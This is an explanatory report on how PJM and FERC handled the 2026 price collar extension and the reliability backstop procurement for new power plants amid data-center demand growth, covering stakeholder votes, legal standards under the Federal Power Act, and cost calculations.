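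On the data center rules, PJM lists scores for twelve competing proposals, none of which came close to 3.335. The highest score was 2.333, for a proposal from a Maryland electric cooperative. PJM's proposal received 1.933, and one from the market monitor, the independent firm that reviews competition in PJM's markets, received 1.994. A proposal backed by Shapiro's office, the data center industry's trade group and two utility companies received 1.904. Only 113 of the 525 voting members voted for or against, including 17 or 18 of the 321 Other Suppliers.

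Reaching a vote can also take years. In October 2023 PJM began working with its members on the markets for reserves, the power plants that stand by in case demand jumps or another plant fails. By July 2026 the group had met 42 times, and its main proposal was due to reach the Members Committee that October. PJM argues that it could have moved faster with an unrestricted right to file.

PJM is not a neutral source for these numbers, because it published them while asking FERC for more control over its own rules. A failed vote also doesn't always mean the process failed, since members may have rejected a bad proposal. Still, the figures support the narrower point that PJM's members rarely agree when a lot of money is at stake. FERC's chairman called the situation a "grave legitimacy crisis" in July 2026, and members and states were still divided over reforms that autumn (Altenburg, 2026, *A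 "Grave Legitimacy Crisis" at PJM*).

### The Fast Path and the backstop

The Critical Issue Fast Path, which grew out of a review in 2018 and 2019, lets the board hear from the members without waiting for them to agree. PJM presents a proposal, and members and others can offer alternatives. In the fourth and last stage, the sponsors argue for their proposals in front of the board, and the Members Committee votes. The vote is advisory, so the board can adopt the winning proposal, change it or choose something else.

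The board had already done this with the data center rules. After all the proposals failed, it decided on its own plan in January, which included the backstop procurement.

The tariff requires much less than a Fast Path. Under section 9.2(b), PJM must consult the Members Committee before filing a tariff change, but it does not need a favorable vote. According to PJM's 2024 staff training materials, PJM could technically file without any stakeholder process, though its practice is to seek endorsement. PJM used the simpler consultation in February 2026 for the price collar extension, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Consults MC on Price Collar Extension, Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026).

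PJM considered doing the same for the backstop. In March its staff listed a plain section 9.2(b) notice among eight possible procedures in *Reliability Backstop Procurement Post-hiatus Stakeholder Process* (Anders, 2026). They settled on a shortened Fast Path, with a members' vote on 27 May and a filing in June. The choice is understandable because the collar already existed and only needed new dates, whereas the backstop would commit customers to long contracts under rules that PJM still had to write. The signatories had called for PJM to skip the Fast Path, but their call could not relieve PJM of its duty to consult, and members still had questions about who would pay.

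The consultation took longer than planned, and PJM put its final proposal to a special meeting of the Members Committee on 30 June, about a month late. The board announced its decision on 27 July, and PJM filed it with FERC on 31 July, two months before the signatories' deadline for starting the auction.

Members and other companies also influenced the design. PJM and its consultant, Charles River Associates, received nearly 450 responses to a request for information, and PJM revised its proposal after hearing comments and alternatives, according to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). Members strongly preferred private contracts between power producers and large customers to a purchase run by PJM. The final plan included both a central purchase and a matchmaking service for private contracts.

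In June the members approved a backstop proposal, one of the few recent times they agreed on something so important. The board was still free to depart from it. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) shows that the board's decision largely followed the proposal from PJM's staff, with some changes. If the vote had failed, the board could have filed the same plan, but it would have had a weaker claim to speak for the region, and more members would probably have opposed the plan at FERC.

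Transmission owners also have influence because they can leave PJM. Blumsack argues that this threat makes it harder for PJM to adopt important but controversial rules. The board prepared for departures in the backstop plan. Before leaving, a transmission owner whose area owed part of the cost would have to pay or provide security for everything the area still owed over the rest of the 15 years.

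## What must FERC find before a PJM rule can take effect?

Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, FERC must find that a rule PJM proposes is just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. PJM has to prove this, but not that its proposal is the best one available, and FERC cannot substitute a plan it prefers. PJM filed the price collar, the first part of the January proposal to win approval, under section 205.

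### A section 205 filing, step by step

PJM files the new tariff language with a letter explaining it and often testimony from economists or engineers. FERC publishes a notice and invites comments, usually for 21 days. Anyone can protest, but only those who formally intervene become parties to the case and can later take it to court. FERC's rules generally bar replies to protests, but FERC often accepts useful ones from PJM and others.

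A change needs 60 days' notice unless FERC shortens the period for good cause, according to the text of section 205 on FindLaw. In practice, if FERC doesn't decide within those 60 days, the change takes effect anyway. A PJM rule on subsidized power plants took effect this way in 2021, after the commissioners split 2–2. Judge Roth (2024), writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this "action by inaction". Opponents could still sue, because in 2018 Congress had allowed appeals in such cases.

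If a filing is incomplete, FERC's staff can send a deficiency letter with questions. PJM's answer counts as an amendment, and an amendment normally starts a new 60-day period, whether or not FERC asked for it. For example, on 31 October 2025 PJM proposed a separate procedure for new plants that take over the grid connections of retiring ones. PJM amended the proposal on 25 November, and FERC accepted it on 29 January, 90 days after the first version, in *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026).

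FERC can accept the change, sometimes on condition that PJM makes small corrections, or reject it. If FERC rejects the change, the old rule stays in force. If the filing raises questions that FERC cannot resolve from written filings alone, it can accept the change but suspend it for up to five months and order a hearing. If the hearing outlasts the suspension, the rule takes effect anyway, and FERC can order refunds if it later finds that a rate increase was too high. FERC used a five-month suspension for PJM's backstop plan in September 2026.

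### What "just and reasonable" means

The Federal Power Act does not define "just and reasonable". Courts treat any rate within a "zone of reasonableness" as lawful. The zone runs from the lowest rate that still gives investors a fair return to the highest that is still fair to customers. For an auction, FERC mainly judges the rules that produce the price.

FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint* (2025), which approved the original price collar, compared the $325 cap with what a new gas plant would need to earn from the capacity market. PJM estimated that amount at $214 per megawatt-day at the time, so the cap was 52% higher. The order also noted that grid operators in New England and New York had caps based on similar formulas. It concluded that $325 was high enough to signal a shortage, without trying to determine the ideal cap.

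A rule is unduly discriminatory if it treats similar companies or customers differently without a good reason. America's Power, a trade group for coal-fired generation, argued that the collar was unduly discriminatory. It predicted that a low cap would make more old plants unprofitable and that PJM would have to keep some open under special contracts. PJM charges the cost of those contracts to customers in particular areas but spreads the cost of capacity across the region. FERC called the prediction speculative and said that PJM was not proposing to change how it divides either cost.

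Several rules can be lawful at once, so whoever writes the filing has a large advantage. FERC wrote in the 2025 order that PJM did not have to show that the collar was better than the rules it replaced. When PJM sought to extend the collar a year later, some commenters wanted a cap of $175 and a floor of $94, while others wanted a cap of about $420. PJM (2026) replied, correctly under the law, that FERC did not need to consider these alternatives if PJM's own numbers were acceptable.

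### How far FERC can rewrite a filing

FERC used to have more freedom to negotiate changes to a proposal. It could reject a filing and list the changes that would make it acceptable, and if PJM agreed, the revised version took effect. *NRG Power Marketing, LLC v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017), written by Judge Kavanaugh for the D.C. Circuit, limited this practice.

The case concerned PJM's Minimum Offer Price Rule, which stops some new plants from offering capacity at artificially low prices. The owner of a subsidized plant, for instance, can offer below cost and lower the price for everyone. Before 2012, a plant could avoid the rule by showing PJM that its costs really were low. Existing power producers disliked these individual reviews, which they thought let subsidized plants through.

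In 2012, power producers and load-serving entities negotiated a deal. PJM would replace the individual reviews with two standard exemptions, one for plants without special subsidies and one for load-serving entities that supply part of their own needs. In return, the rule would apply to other new plants for three years instead of one. More than two-thirds of PJM's stakeholders endorsed the deal, and PJM asked FERC to treat it as a "hard-fought compromise package".

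In May 2013 FERC said it would accept the package's two exemptions only if PJM also kept the individual reviews, and it refused the three-year period. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, FERC kept the parts that load-serving entities wanted and rejected those that existing producers wanted. PJM agreed to the changes, but the producers challenged them in court and won.

Kavanaugh described FERC's role under section 205 as "passive and reactive". FERC may suggest minor changes, but it may not turn a proposal into an "entirely different rate design" or impose only half of it. PJM's agreement to FERC's changes made no difference because, according to FERC Blog, the court reasoned that a utility's consent "does not cure the harms to the utility's customers", who are entitled to see in the original filing what kind of change is coming.

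FERC can still reject a filing and explain what it would approve. PJM can then file a new version, with a new notice and another 60 days. This is slower, but everyone gets to comment on the actual proposal. The ruling also protects political bargains from piecemeal changes. For example, FERC probably could not have accepted the price collar's cap and removed its floor, as several protesters wanted.

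### When FERC can write the rule itself

Once FERC finds under section 206 that an existing rule is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, it must set a just and reasonable replacement. It can choose one that neither PJM nor the complainant suggested. FERC often tells PJM what the new rule must achieve and has PJM draft the wording.

| | Section 205 | Section 206 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the case | PJM, for rules it has the right to file | A complainant or FERC |
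| Required finding | The proposed rule is just and reasonable | The existing rule is unlawful and the replacement is just and reasonable |
| Who must prove it | PJM | The complainant or FERC |
| Time limit | 60 days, unless PJM amends the filing or requests a later date | No fixed deadline |
| FERC's power to rewrite | Minor changes, with PJM's consent | Free to set the replacement |

Finding the existing rule unlawful is the hard part. Kavanaugh noted that FERC must show that existing rates fall "entirely outside the zone of reasonableness", so a rule can survive even if it is outdated or worse than the alternatives. A complainant who wins may get refunds for a 15-month period. FERC sets the start date, which can be no earlier than the complaint and no later than five months after it, according to FindLaw.

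FERC recently applied section 206 to PJM's rules for data centers built beside power plants. In February 2025 it ordered PJM to justify those rules or propose changes. Ten months later, on 18 December, it found them unjust and unreasonable and directed PJM to write clear new ones, as described in K&L Gates' *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

In the same order, FERC told PJM to report by 19 January 2026 on its plans for faster grid connections, better demand forecasts and changes to its backstop mechanism, according to Certrec's *FERC Directs Nation's Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules*. FERC had therefore asked about a backstop four weeks before the White House event, but it asked for a report and left PJM to decide what to file.

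PJM can also use both sections together. In December 2014 it made one filing under section 205 and another under section 206 to propose tougher penalties for plants that failed to deliver the capacity they had sold, according to the D.C. Circuit (2017).

### Rehearing and appeal

Anyone who wants to challenge a FERC order in court must first ask FERC to reconsider it. A party has 30 days from the order to request this rehearing and must list its objections, because it generally cannot raise new ones in court. If FERC does not act within 30 days, the request counts as denied. The party then has 60 days to file a challenge in a federal appeals court.

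FERC used to avoid the 30-day limit by issuing short orders that gave it more time. In the NRG case the producers waited from 2013 until October 2015 for an answer. The D.C. Circuit ended that practice in 2020. FERC can still publish a fuller response after the 30 days, but the challenger no longer has to wait for it.

Neither step automatically suspends the rule, so PJM can hold an auction while a challenge is pending. Judges also give FERC considerable discretion on economic questions. The D.C. Circuit (2023) denied a group of petitions and described its job as checking that FERC had "rationally explained the basis for its decisions" and considered the relevant evidence.

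FERC sometimes loses these cases. In January 2026 the same court ruled against its refusal to change the results of a PJM capacity auction that had raised customers' rates, according to Bloomberg Law's *FERC Capacity Auction Orders for Energy Prices Slashed on Appeal* (2026). Disputes can also last for years. FERC first ruled in May 2020 on a change to how PJM prices reserves, and was still dealing with the case in February 2026, when it issued its *Order on Remand* (2026). A favorable FERC order is therefore valuable to an investor in a power plant, but it isn't final.

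### The original price collar

In the section 206 complaint that led to the collar, Shapiro argued that PJM's price limits could cost customers up to $20.4 billion over two delivery years without bringing much new supply, because developers could not connect new plants in time. He asked FERC to lower the cap. Power producers replied that he had not shown that the existing cap was unlawful.

After settling with Shapiro, PJM filed the collar under section 205, so it only had to show that the collar was just and reasonable. It still maintained that its existing rules were just and reasonable as well. Shapiro got a lower cap without having to prove that the old one was illegal, and FERC dismissed his complaint when it approved the filing.

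PJM had expected a cap of about $500 for the next auction and a floor of zero. It lowered the cap by $175 and raised the floor by the same amount, so that producers would get some protection in return for giving up the highest prices. The tariff states the limits as $256.75 and $138.25 per megawatt-day of installed capacity. PJM divides these by the rating of a typical new gas turbine, and a rating of 79% gives about $325 and $175. The rating changes from year to year, so the cap was $329.17 in one auction, at a rating of 78%, and $333.44 in the next, at 77%. A turbine's owner would collect the same amount at the cap in either year, because a lower rating means selling less capacity at a higher price.

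FERC approved the collar on 21 April 2025, the 60th day after the filing. The commissioners relied heavily on the collar being temporary. It would cover two delivery years while PJM completed its next review of the auction's demand curve. PJM had last reviewed the curve in 2022 and had not studied such a combination of fast-growing demand, plant retirements and slow construction.

Some opponents also complained that PJM had settled the terms before consulting its members. LS Power, a power plant developer, said PJM consulted them nine days after Pennsylvania had announced the deal. FERC answered that nobody had shown a breach of PJM's tariff or governing documents, so the late consultation did not make the filing unlawful.

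Commissioner Lindsay See did not take part in the 4–0 vote. Opponents of the floor then asked for rehearing, and PJM (2025) defended it in June by pointing to a similar floor that FERC had once allowed in New England. The majority upheld its decision over See's dissent in September, after PJM had held the first auction under the collar.

See objected only to the floor, the one part of the collar at issue on rehearing. Each megawatt of capacity beyond the reliability requirement is worth less than the last, and on PJM's ordinary demand curve the price fell to zero at 104.5% of the requirement. With the floor, PJM would have to pay $175 for every additional megawatt offered. In the dissent published by FERC, See called this "at odds with economic logic" and worried that it would encourage more proposals designed to dictate auction results.

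The economic argument is sound, but the floor has not cost customers anything so far, because all three auctions under the collar ended at the cap. PJM had predicted this. It calculated that, at the floor price, it would have to buy about 230,000 MW, roughly 65% more than it needed, before customers paid as much as the $14.7 billion for 2025/2026. Commissioner See conceded that the harm might never occur, but would not approve an unreasonable rate in the hope that it would have no effect.

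### The new demand curve and the collar's extension

On 21 January 2026, days after the White House event, FERC approved the new demand curve for which the original collar had been a stopgap. The curve takes effect with the 2028/2029 delivery year and would have allowed prices of up to about $550 without a collar. In a concurrence, Commissioner David Rosner praised PJM for winning the support of a supermajority of its stakeholders for the curve. He also welcomed the Statement of Principles, but said FERC would judge PJM's eventual proposals on the full record.

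The approval made keeping the collar harder to justify, because the main reason for it had now expired. PJM acknowledged this in its *Proposal to Extend The Price Cap and Price Floor* (2026) and offered new reasons. The December 2025 auction had fallen well short of its reserve target. PJM was also planning a backstop procurement, which might draw new plants away from the ordinary auctions, so higher prices there could cost customers more without attracting much supply. Finally, the auctions for the two additional years would take place only about 23 and 29 months ahead, too little time for many new plants.

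The extension went from question to approval in a little over three months:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 January | PJM's board asks for views on extending the collar |
| 12 February | The board decides to seek the extension |
| 19–20 February | PJM consults the Members Committee and the transmission owners |
| 27 February | PJM files the proposal under section 205 |
| 20 March | Supporters and opponents file comments |
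| 6 April | PJM answers the protests |
| 28 April | FERC accepts the extension, again on the 60th day |

The schedule almost failed because PJM had to publish certain demand curves for the next auction by 31 March, four weeks before FERC's deadline to act. PJM asked to wait until 5 May to avoid publishing two sets of curves (FERC 2026). FERC granted the delay on 25 March.

PJM also told FERC that the support of federal and state policymakers deserved "considerable deference", but added that its board had acted independently. Section 205 gives such support no formal weight. The White House and the governors could give PJM a reason to file, but PJM still had to justify the collar.

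FERC accepted the extension as a temporary measure to keep prices stable while PJM worked on broader reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report. The commissioners also found that it would protect customers while still signaling a need for more supply. The extension covers the 2028/2029 auction, which PJM held this summer, and the 2029/2030 auction, which the American Public Power Association listed as closing on 15 December. The new demand curve is due to apply without a collar from 2030/2031.

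FERC had approved two caps for the same auction, about $550 in January and $325 in April. Section 205 allows this because both can fall within the zone of reasonableness. But the $325 cap had become tighter relative to PJM's estimate of what a new plant needed to earn. That estimate had risen from $214 to $289, so the cap was only 12% above it, compared with 52% in 2025. FERC had written in the January order that prices should be able to rise above what a new plant needs to earn in years when supply is tight, so that they match that level on average over the long term. A low cap is easier to reconcile with that principle if it lasts only two years.

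Rosner voted for the extension with evident reluctance. In a concurrence published by FERC (2026), Rosner sympathized with the protesters and warned that the collar would make matters worse unless PJM and the states also changed their rules. Rosner wanted the backstop to finance new plants soon, market reforms to support investment later, and the states to issue permits faster. None of these was a binding condition, and FERC approved the cap before PJM had filed the backstop plan that was supposed to make up for it.

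### The expedited interconnection track

By June 2026 FERC had also accepted PJM's expedited interconnection track, which lets up to 20 power plant projects over two years connect to the grid faster. The track is part of PJM's response to the demand for quicker connections, but is much narrower than the 150-day limit on all future studies that the White House and the governors requested.

Each developer must commit to a firm date for starting operation and get the state to promise a faster decision on the site. The aim is to have the plant running within three years. A concurrence published by FERC (2026) emphasized that the order "will not by itself get badly needed steel in the ground", because states decide where plants and power lines can go. A state can therefore keep a project off the track by withholding its promise, and a governor who signed the Statement of Principles can help a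 project qualify by arranging one.

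## How did PJM turn the request into a plan for buying new power plants?

On 31 July 2026, six and a half months after the White House event, PJM asked FERC for permission to buy up to 6,831 MW of new capacity. It proposed commitments of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. By then PJM had moved the purchase date twice, its members had voted down the staff's version of the plan, and a second capacity auction had fallen short.

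### The board's letter of 16 January

PJM's board issued its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) on the day of the White House announcement, but the letter concluded a separate consultation on data centers that PJM had begun the previous August. The board did not mention the Statement of Principles in the letter, although the two documents covered many of the same issues.

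The board told PJM's staff to start work at once on a backstop procurement large enough to meet the region's full reliability requirement. It also ordered stricter forecasts of large loads, a faster connection track for some new plants, and a review of whether PJM's markets still encourage investment. Data centers that brought no new supply would have to cut their consumption before other customers in a shortage.

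PJM's tariff already included a backstop auction, but it requires three consecutive shortfalls, and the third could come no earlier than December 2026. Even if PJM had waited, it would have had to write more detailed rules for the auction.

The board left most of the terms open. The signatories had specified a 15-year guarantee and a start by September 2026, but the board said only that the design should include a price, a term and a quantity. It asked staff to consider charging load-serving entities that were short of capacity because of new demand, though it did not commit to doing so. It also had not yet decided whether to extend the price collar.

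The board also called the procurement a transitional measure and said it did not want PJM to be a regular buyer of power plants over the longer term. It pointed staff to design ideas from a group of power and technology companies that included Constellation, Talen, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. PJM described these plans to FERC on 20 January in the report FERC had requested in December (PJM, 2026).

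### A date that moved twice

PJM held seven workshops on the backstop between 6 February and 5 March, according to its *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026). It then took five weeks to write a plan. Advanced Energy United reported that PJM still intended at that point to start buying in September.

The board opened the Fast Path on 8 April, and staff presented their design to members on 16 April (PJM, 2026). Staff proposed to base the quantity to be bought on the forecast growth in large loads between the summers of 2026 and 2029. Local utilities would then revise the figure after talking to their customers and state commissions. A diagram of the process used a target of 10,000 MW.

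The purchase had been delayed until March 2027. PJM wanted to give data centers and power producers about six months to sign private contracts, and then buy only what was still needed. Nearly all of PJM's members preferred this order, according to Advanced Energy United's *PJM Bulletin*. It could also save ordinary customers money, since they might have to pay for what PJM bought and each private contract would reduce that amount.

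But the new date was six months past the signatories' deadline. FERC's commissioners criticized PJM on 16 April, the day members began discussing the plan. Energy Central, a trade publication, described FERC's continuing criticism of PJM as "often stinging". At PJM's annual meeting on 11 May, Governor Moore of Maryland demanded an auction in September with 15 years of price certainty (Advanced Energy United). FERC Chairman Swett criticized PJM there and also wanted the purchase to begin in September.

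Eight days later the board restored the September date. Paula Conboy, the board's chair, wrote that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk" (quoted in Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*). The board also brought forward the search for private contracts and merged the consultation with the one on cutting data centers' consumption, according to New Project Media's *PJM to expedite emergency backstop procurement*.

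PJM was free to keep the later date, but it had good reason to meet the chairman's timetable because the commission would rule on the plan.

### The members' vote

Members voted on 13 backstop proposals on 30 June. PJM's *Members Committee Two Hundred Eighty-fourth Meeting* (2026) lists sponsors including the market monitor, consumer advocates, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), and two groups of power producers, one led by Constellation and Vistra and the other including LS Power. The main contest was between PJM's staff and a coalition of utilities and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group.

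PJM's staff and a coalition that included Exelon, Dominion and PPL disagreed over who should decide how much capacity to buy. The staff wanted to buy enough to cover the region's whole shortfall. Under the coalition's plan, utilities, other load-serving entities and possibly data centers would tell PJM how much capacity they wanted, and PJM would buy that amount. Load-serving entities would then bill the large loads for it. The coalition argued that this would keep PJM from buying too much and shifting the cost to other customers (Utility Dive).

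The coalition also wanted PJM to favor new plants near the data centers they would serve. A distant plant might do less for reliability where it was needed and could require new transmission lines.

The coalition's proposal was the only one that passed, with more than two-thirds of the sector-weighted vote. The staff's proposal scored 1.496 out of 5, less than half of what it needed. PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2026) gives the following breakdown for the staff's plan:

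| Sector | For | Against | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Use Customers | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Transmission Owners | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Generation Owners | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.533 |
| Electric Distributors | 2 | 15 | 3 | 0.118 |
| Other Suppliers | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.545 |
| **Total** | **19** | **51** | **9** | **1.496** |

Every consumer advocate and industrial company that voted opposed the staff's plan. Constellation and Amazon, two of the companies whose ideas the board had recommended in January, also voted against it, although Talen voted for it. Only 79 of 526 eligible members voted or abstained, so the result reflects the views of the most engaged companies more than those of the full membership.

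Swett then took the unusual step of asking PJM to poll its members on questions that FERC had written, mostly about where federal authority over data centers ends and how the backstop would affect the ordinary auctions. The poll closed on 10 July, the day the board had hoped to file its plan.

The board announced its decision in PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), dated 27 July. It acknowledged the coalition's support but set the coalition's plan aside because voluntary subscriptions might not cover the shortfall. That worry is reasonable, since a shortage affects the whole grid and a utility could subscribe to very little and rely on capacity that others had paid for. The members' concern was also reasonable, because PJM could commit customers to 15 years of payments for capacity meant to serve data centers that never open.

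The board adopted one feature of the coalition's plan, a limit on the average price. The staff's June version would have excluded every offer above $555 per megawatt-day (PJM, 2026).

### The July auction

While members were voting on the backstop, PJM was collecting offers for the ordinary capacity auction for 2028/2029. The offer window ran from 30 June to 7 July, and PJM announced the results on 14 July. The price was again at the cap. PJM bought 138 GW for $16.4 billion, according to EUCI's *Facing Economic, Capacity and Regulatory Pressures, PJM Offers New Policies*.

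Customers would pay about as much as for the previous delivery year, but the shortfall, at 6,831 MW, was slightly larger than in December.

Based on this result, PJM used the measured shortfall as its initial target for the size of the backstop, instead of a forecast that utilities could revise.

### How much PJM would buy, and from whom

PJM filed the plan under section 205 in docket ER26-3380. It asked FERC to approve it by 29 September, the 60th day, so that sellers could submit offers from 30 September to 21 October. PJM planned to announce the winners on 2 December, a week before the next capacity auction opened.

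The target of 6,831 MW was a maximum. PJM would subtract three kinds of new supply to avoid buying capacity twice for the same data center:

- capacity from new plants under signed private contracts
- new plants in a utility's approved long-term resource plan
- reductions in consumption to which large loads had committed themselves

For example, if a data center signed a contract for 500 MW of rated capacity from a new plant, the target would fall to 6,331 MW. A contract with an existing plant would not count, because it adds nothing to the region's supply. PJM scheduled the final target for 18 November, almost a month after the deadline for offers, so sellers would have to name a price without knowing how much PJM would buy.

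PJM had already started a matchmaking service to encourage private contracts. It opened applications to buyers and sellers on 9 June, expected the first matches in August and planned to run the service for six to nine months. A project that found no buyer could enter the central procurement, but its offer would be binding, so the developer could not withdraw it for a better private deal. Developers whose offers PJM rejected could go back to looking for private buyers.

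According to PJM's description of its decision, the board also allowed two narrow opt-outs. One is for areas where the state does not regulate the local utility's rates. The utility must show that it cannot charge the cost to the large loads responsible, and it needs written support from the governor, its retail regulator and the large customer concerned. The other is for areas that meet their needs through programs written into state law that reduce consumption at peak times. PJM excluded utilities that arrange their own capacity outside the auction from both the target and the bill.

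Four conditions determined which power plants could take part:

- The project must add generating capacity to the system.
- Its right to deliver capacity to the grid must be new, or come from a plant that had closed or whose closure the owner had announced by 10 April 2026.
- It must not already have a commitment to supply capacity from an auction for 2028/2029 or earlier.
- It must be able to start operating by 1 June 2032.

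The third condition stops a developer from selling the same plant twice at different prices. The plan did not require a particular fuel or round-the-clock output. Wind, solar and storage projects could compete, although PJM would count only their rated capacity. Groups of customers could also offer to cut their consumption if they had identified sites and signed contracts for the full term.

PJM gave the winners no faster route to a grid connection. A developer that won a 15-year commitment could still have to complete the ordinary interconnection studies, and would need to include the cost of any grid upgrades in its offer. The commitment was meant to reduce uncertainty about revenue, and PJM left slow connections to its other reforms.

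Even if every winning project opened, the purchase would not cover PJM's expected needs for long. In March, Advanced Energy United estimated that the region would be 24 GW short by 2030, more than three times the target.

### How PJM would choose among offers

PJM and its consultant, Charles River Associates, would first check whether each project met the conditions. They would then rank the remaining offers by the earliest delivery year in which each could supply capacity. They would compare prices only among projects with the same starting year. To do so, PJM would convert each offer into a levelized cost, a single constant price equivalent to the prices offered over the term.

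This ranking could be expensive. Suppose PJM needed another 1,000 MW and had two offers of that size, one at $540 per megawatt-day starting in 2029/2030 and the other at $380 starting a year later. It would take the first. All commitments end with the 2042/2043 delivery year, so the first plant would receive $540 for 14 years, while the second would have received $380 for 13. Before counting market revenues, the first offer would cost about $956 million more and provide one extra year of capacity. That year is valuable in a shortage, but PJM's ranking doesn't limit what customers should pay for it in any single comparison.

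The average price limit was the main restraint. PJM would accept offers above $555 as long as cheaper ones kept the average within the limit. For instance, 3,000 MW at $500 and 1,000 MW at $700 average $550. Under the June version, PJM would have had to reject the $700 offer. The board's change gave developers more flexibility but weakened the incentive for an early project with few competitors to keep its price below $555.

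PJM took the $555 figure from the top of the 2028/2029 demand curve, the highest price the ordinary auction could have reached without the collar. It is 71% above the collar's $325 cap, so PJM was proposing to pay new plants a price that existing plants could not receive.

The fixed end date gave developers another reason to build quickly. Only a plant that supplies capacity from June 2028 could get the full 15 years. One that starts in June 2032, the latest date allowed, would get 11.

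### What plants would earn and customers would pay

Each winner would receive the price it had offered, rather than a common auction price. The payment would cover only capacity, so the owner would still earn or lose money on the electricity it sells.

PJM would use this price in a contract for differences, in which one side pays the other the gap between an agreed price and a market price. The plant's owner would have to offer the committed capacity at $0 in the ordinary capacity auctions, so that it would almost certainly be accepted, and would receive the auction price. The backstop would then make up only the difference, if any, between the auction price and the agreed price.

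PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026) includes two examples for a plant with 50 MW of rated capacity. The amounts are per day:

| | Auction price below the agreed price | Auction price above the agreed price |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed price per MW | $250 | $200 |
| Auction price per MW | $200 | $250 |
| Paid through the auction | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| Backstop payment | $2,500 to the plant | $2,500 from the plant |
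| Plant's total | $12,500 | $10,000 |

The owner gives up the benefit of high auction prices in return for protection from low ones. It still bears the risk that PJM will lower the plant's rating, because PJM would pay only for the capacity the plant delivers.

Ignoring market revenues and assuming that PJM bought the full target at the average limit, the maximum annual cost would be:

6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days = about $1.38 billion

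Over 15 years that comes to $20.8 billion. The true maximum is probably lower, because few large plants could start by June 2028. If every plant started in June 2032, the total would be $15.2 billion. Private contracts would also reduce the target.

The backstop would cost much less after counting auction revenues. If the auction price stayed at $325 per megawatt-day, the backstop would pay the remaining $230, or about $573 million a year. If the auction price were $600, the plants would pay back about $112 million a year.

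Customers would still pay the other $325 through the ordinary capacity market, which is funded by load-serving entities across the region. PJM would charge only the difference to areas with growing large loads, so in the $325 case, the charge aimed at data centers would cover 41% of what the new plants receive. The plants might also lower auction prices for everyone by adding supply, so their net effect on bills is hard to predict.

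If a plant opened late, its owner would pay a charge equal to 20% of the agreed price for each day of delay. After three years PJM would cancel the commitment. Owners would not owe the charge if grid upgrades were the only cause of the delay.

PJM's role was mainly administrative. Under its *Draft Manual Language for Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), PJM would select the winners with Charles River Associates. It would charge load-serving entities through a new line on its monthly invoices and pass the money on to the plants. PJM would not own or fund the plants itself, and if one load-serving entity defaulted, the others in the procurement would cover the loss. In the private deals, PJM would only introduce the parties.

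### The filing and the January request compared

The American Public Power Association reported that PJM said its filing was consistent with the board's January letter and the goals of the governors and the White House council. That was largely true of the central purchase, but the filing did not cover some of the other requests.

| January request | PJM's response by 31 July |
|---|---|
| Begin the auction by September 2026 | Offers from 30 September, if FERC approved the plan in time |
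| Guarantee a price for 15 years | A fixed capacity price for 11 to 15 years, depending on the starting date |
| Bring in new power plants | New supply of any type, including reduced consumption |
| Charge load-serving entities with new data centers first | Charges to load-serving entities in areas with growing large loads |
| Spare data centers that bring capacity or agree to cut consumption | A lower target to reflect such arrangements |
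| Hold no further Fast Path | A Fast Path from April to June |
| Extend the price collar for two auctions | A separate filing, which FERC accepted in April |
| Remove speculative data centers from forecasts | Stricter evidence for the 2027 forecast, and a registry of large loads |
| Complete interconnection studies within 150 days | No special track for backstop winners; a separate fast track for up to 20 projects |
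| Reform the capacity market before the May 2027 auction | A review, with a filing expected during 2027 |

The market reform was furthest behind. In May, PJM published a paper with three possible directions: long-term contracts for most demand, different reliability standards for different areas, or a shift of plants' income from the capacity market to the energy market. PJM was still holding workshops on them when it filed the backstop.

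The stricter forecasting rules came too late for the backstop. PJM used its 2026 forecast to divide the target among areas, but the board did not require all the improvements until the 2027 forecast.

The board went further than the signatories had asked by telling staff to leave additional large loads out of the demand used in capacity auctions from 2029/2030 until those loads had arranged enough new supply. It had rejected a similar idea in January because it expected auction prices to stay high anyway and existing customers to pay the costs that data centers avoided. By July it had concluded that data centers that brought no supply should not raise existing customers' capacity costs. The board did not explain in its letter why its earlier objection no longer applied.

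The request and the filing differed most on who would finally pay. If a local utility did not identify the customers responsible, PJM would charge all electricity users in that utility's area, including households. PJM told FERC that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

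## What did FERC decide about the backstop procurement, and where does it stand?

On 29 September 2026 FERC accepted PJM's plan for the backstop procurement but suspended it for five months. FERC had concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, what companies would owe if they left PJM, and how much collateral load-serving entities would have to post. PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October that would have it take offers in March 2027 and announce the winners on 10 May. As of 27 November, Troutman Energy Report had listed no FERC ruling on the revision. Utilities have lowered their forecasts for data centers, and PJM may end up buying less than a tenth of what it first planned.

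### The September order

FERC acted on the last day of the 60-day period, one day before PJM was due to start taking offers. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that the commission approved the plan only in part and focused on who would pay. Chairman Swett called the situation at PJM a "mess".

FERC sent only three terms to a paper hearing, in which the parties argue in writing instead of questioning witnesses before a judge. According to Troutman Energy Report, the terms were the allocation of costs, the rules for leaving PJM and the collateral for load-serving entities. The hearing did not cover the central purchase, the commitments of up to 15 years or the average price limit of $555 per megawatt-day. FERC had therefore accepted the main request of the signatories of the Statement of Principles, a long-term price guarantee for new plants, but they did not get the September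 start they wanted.

FERC could have chosen a shorter suspension and let PJM select plants while the hearing continued, since the choice of plants does not depend on how customers split the cost. But PJM would then have made commitments of up to 15 years before anyone knew who would pay for them. Load-serving entities could not have set their prices with confidence, and banks lending to new plants would have had to guess how secure the payments were.

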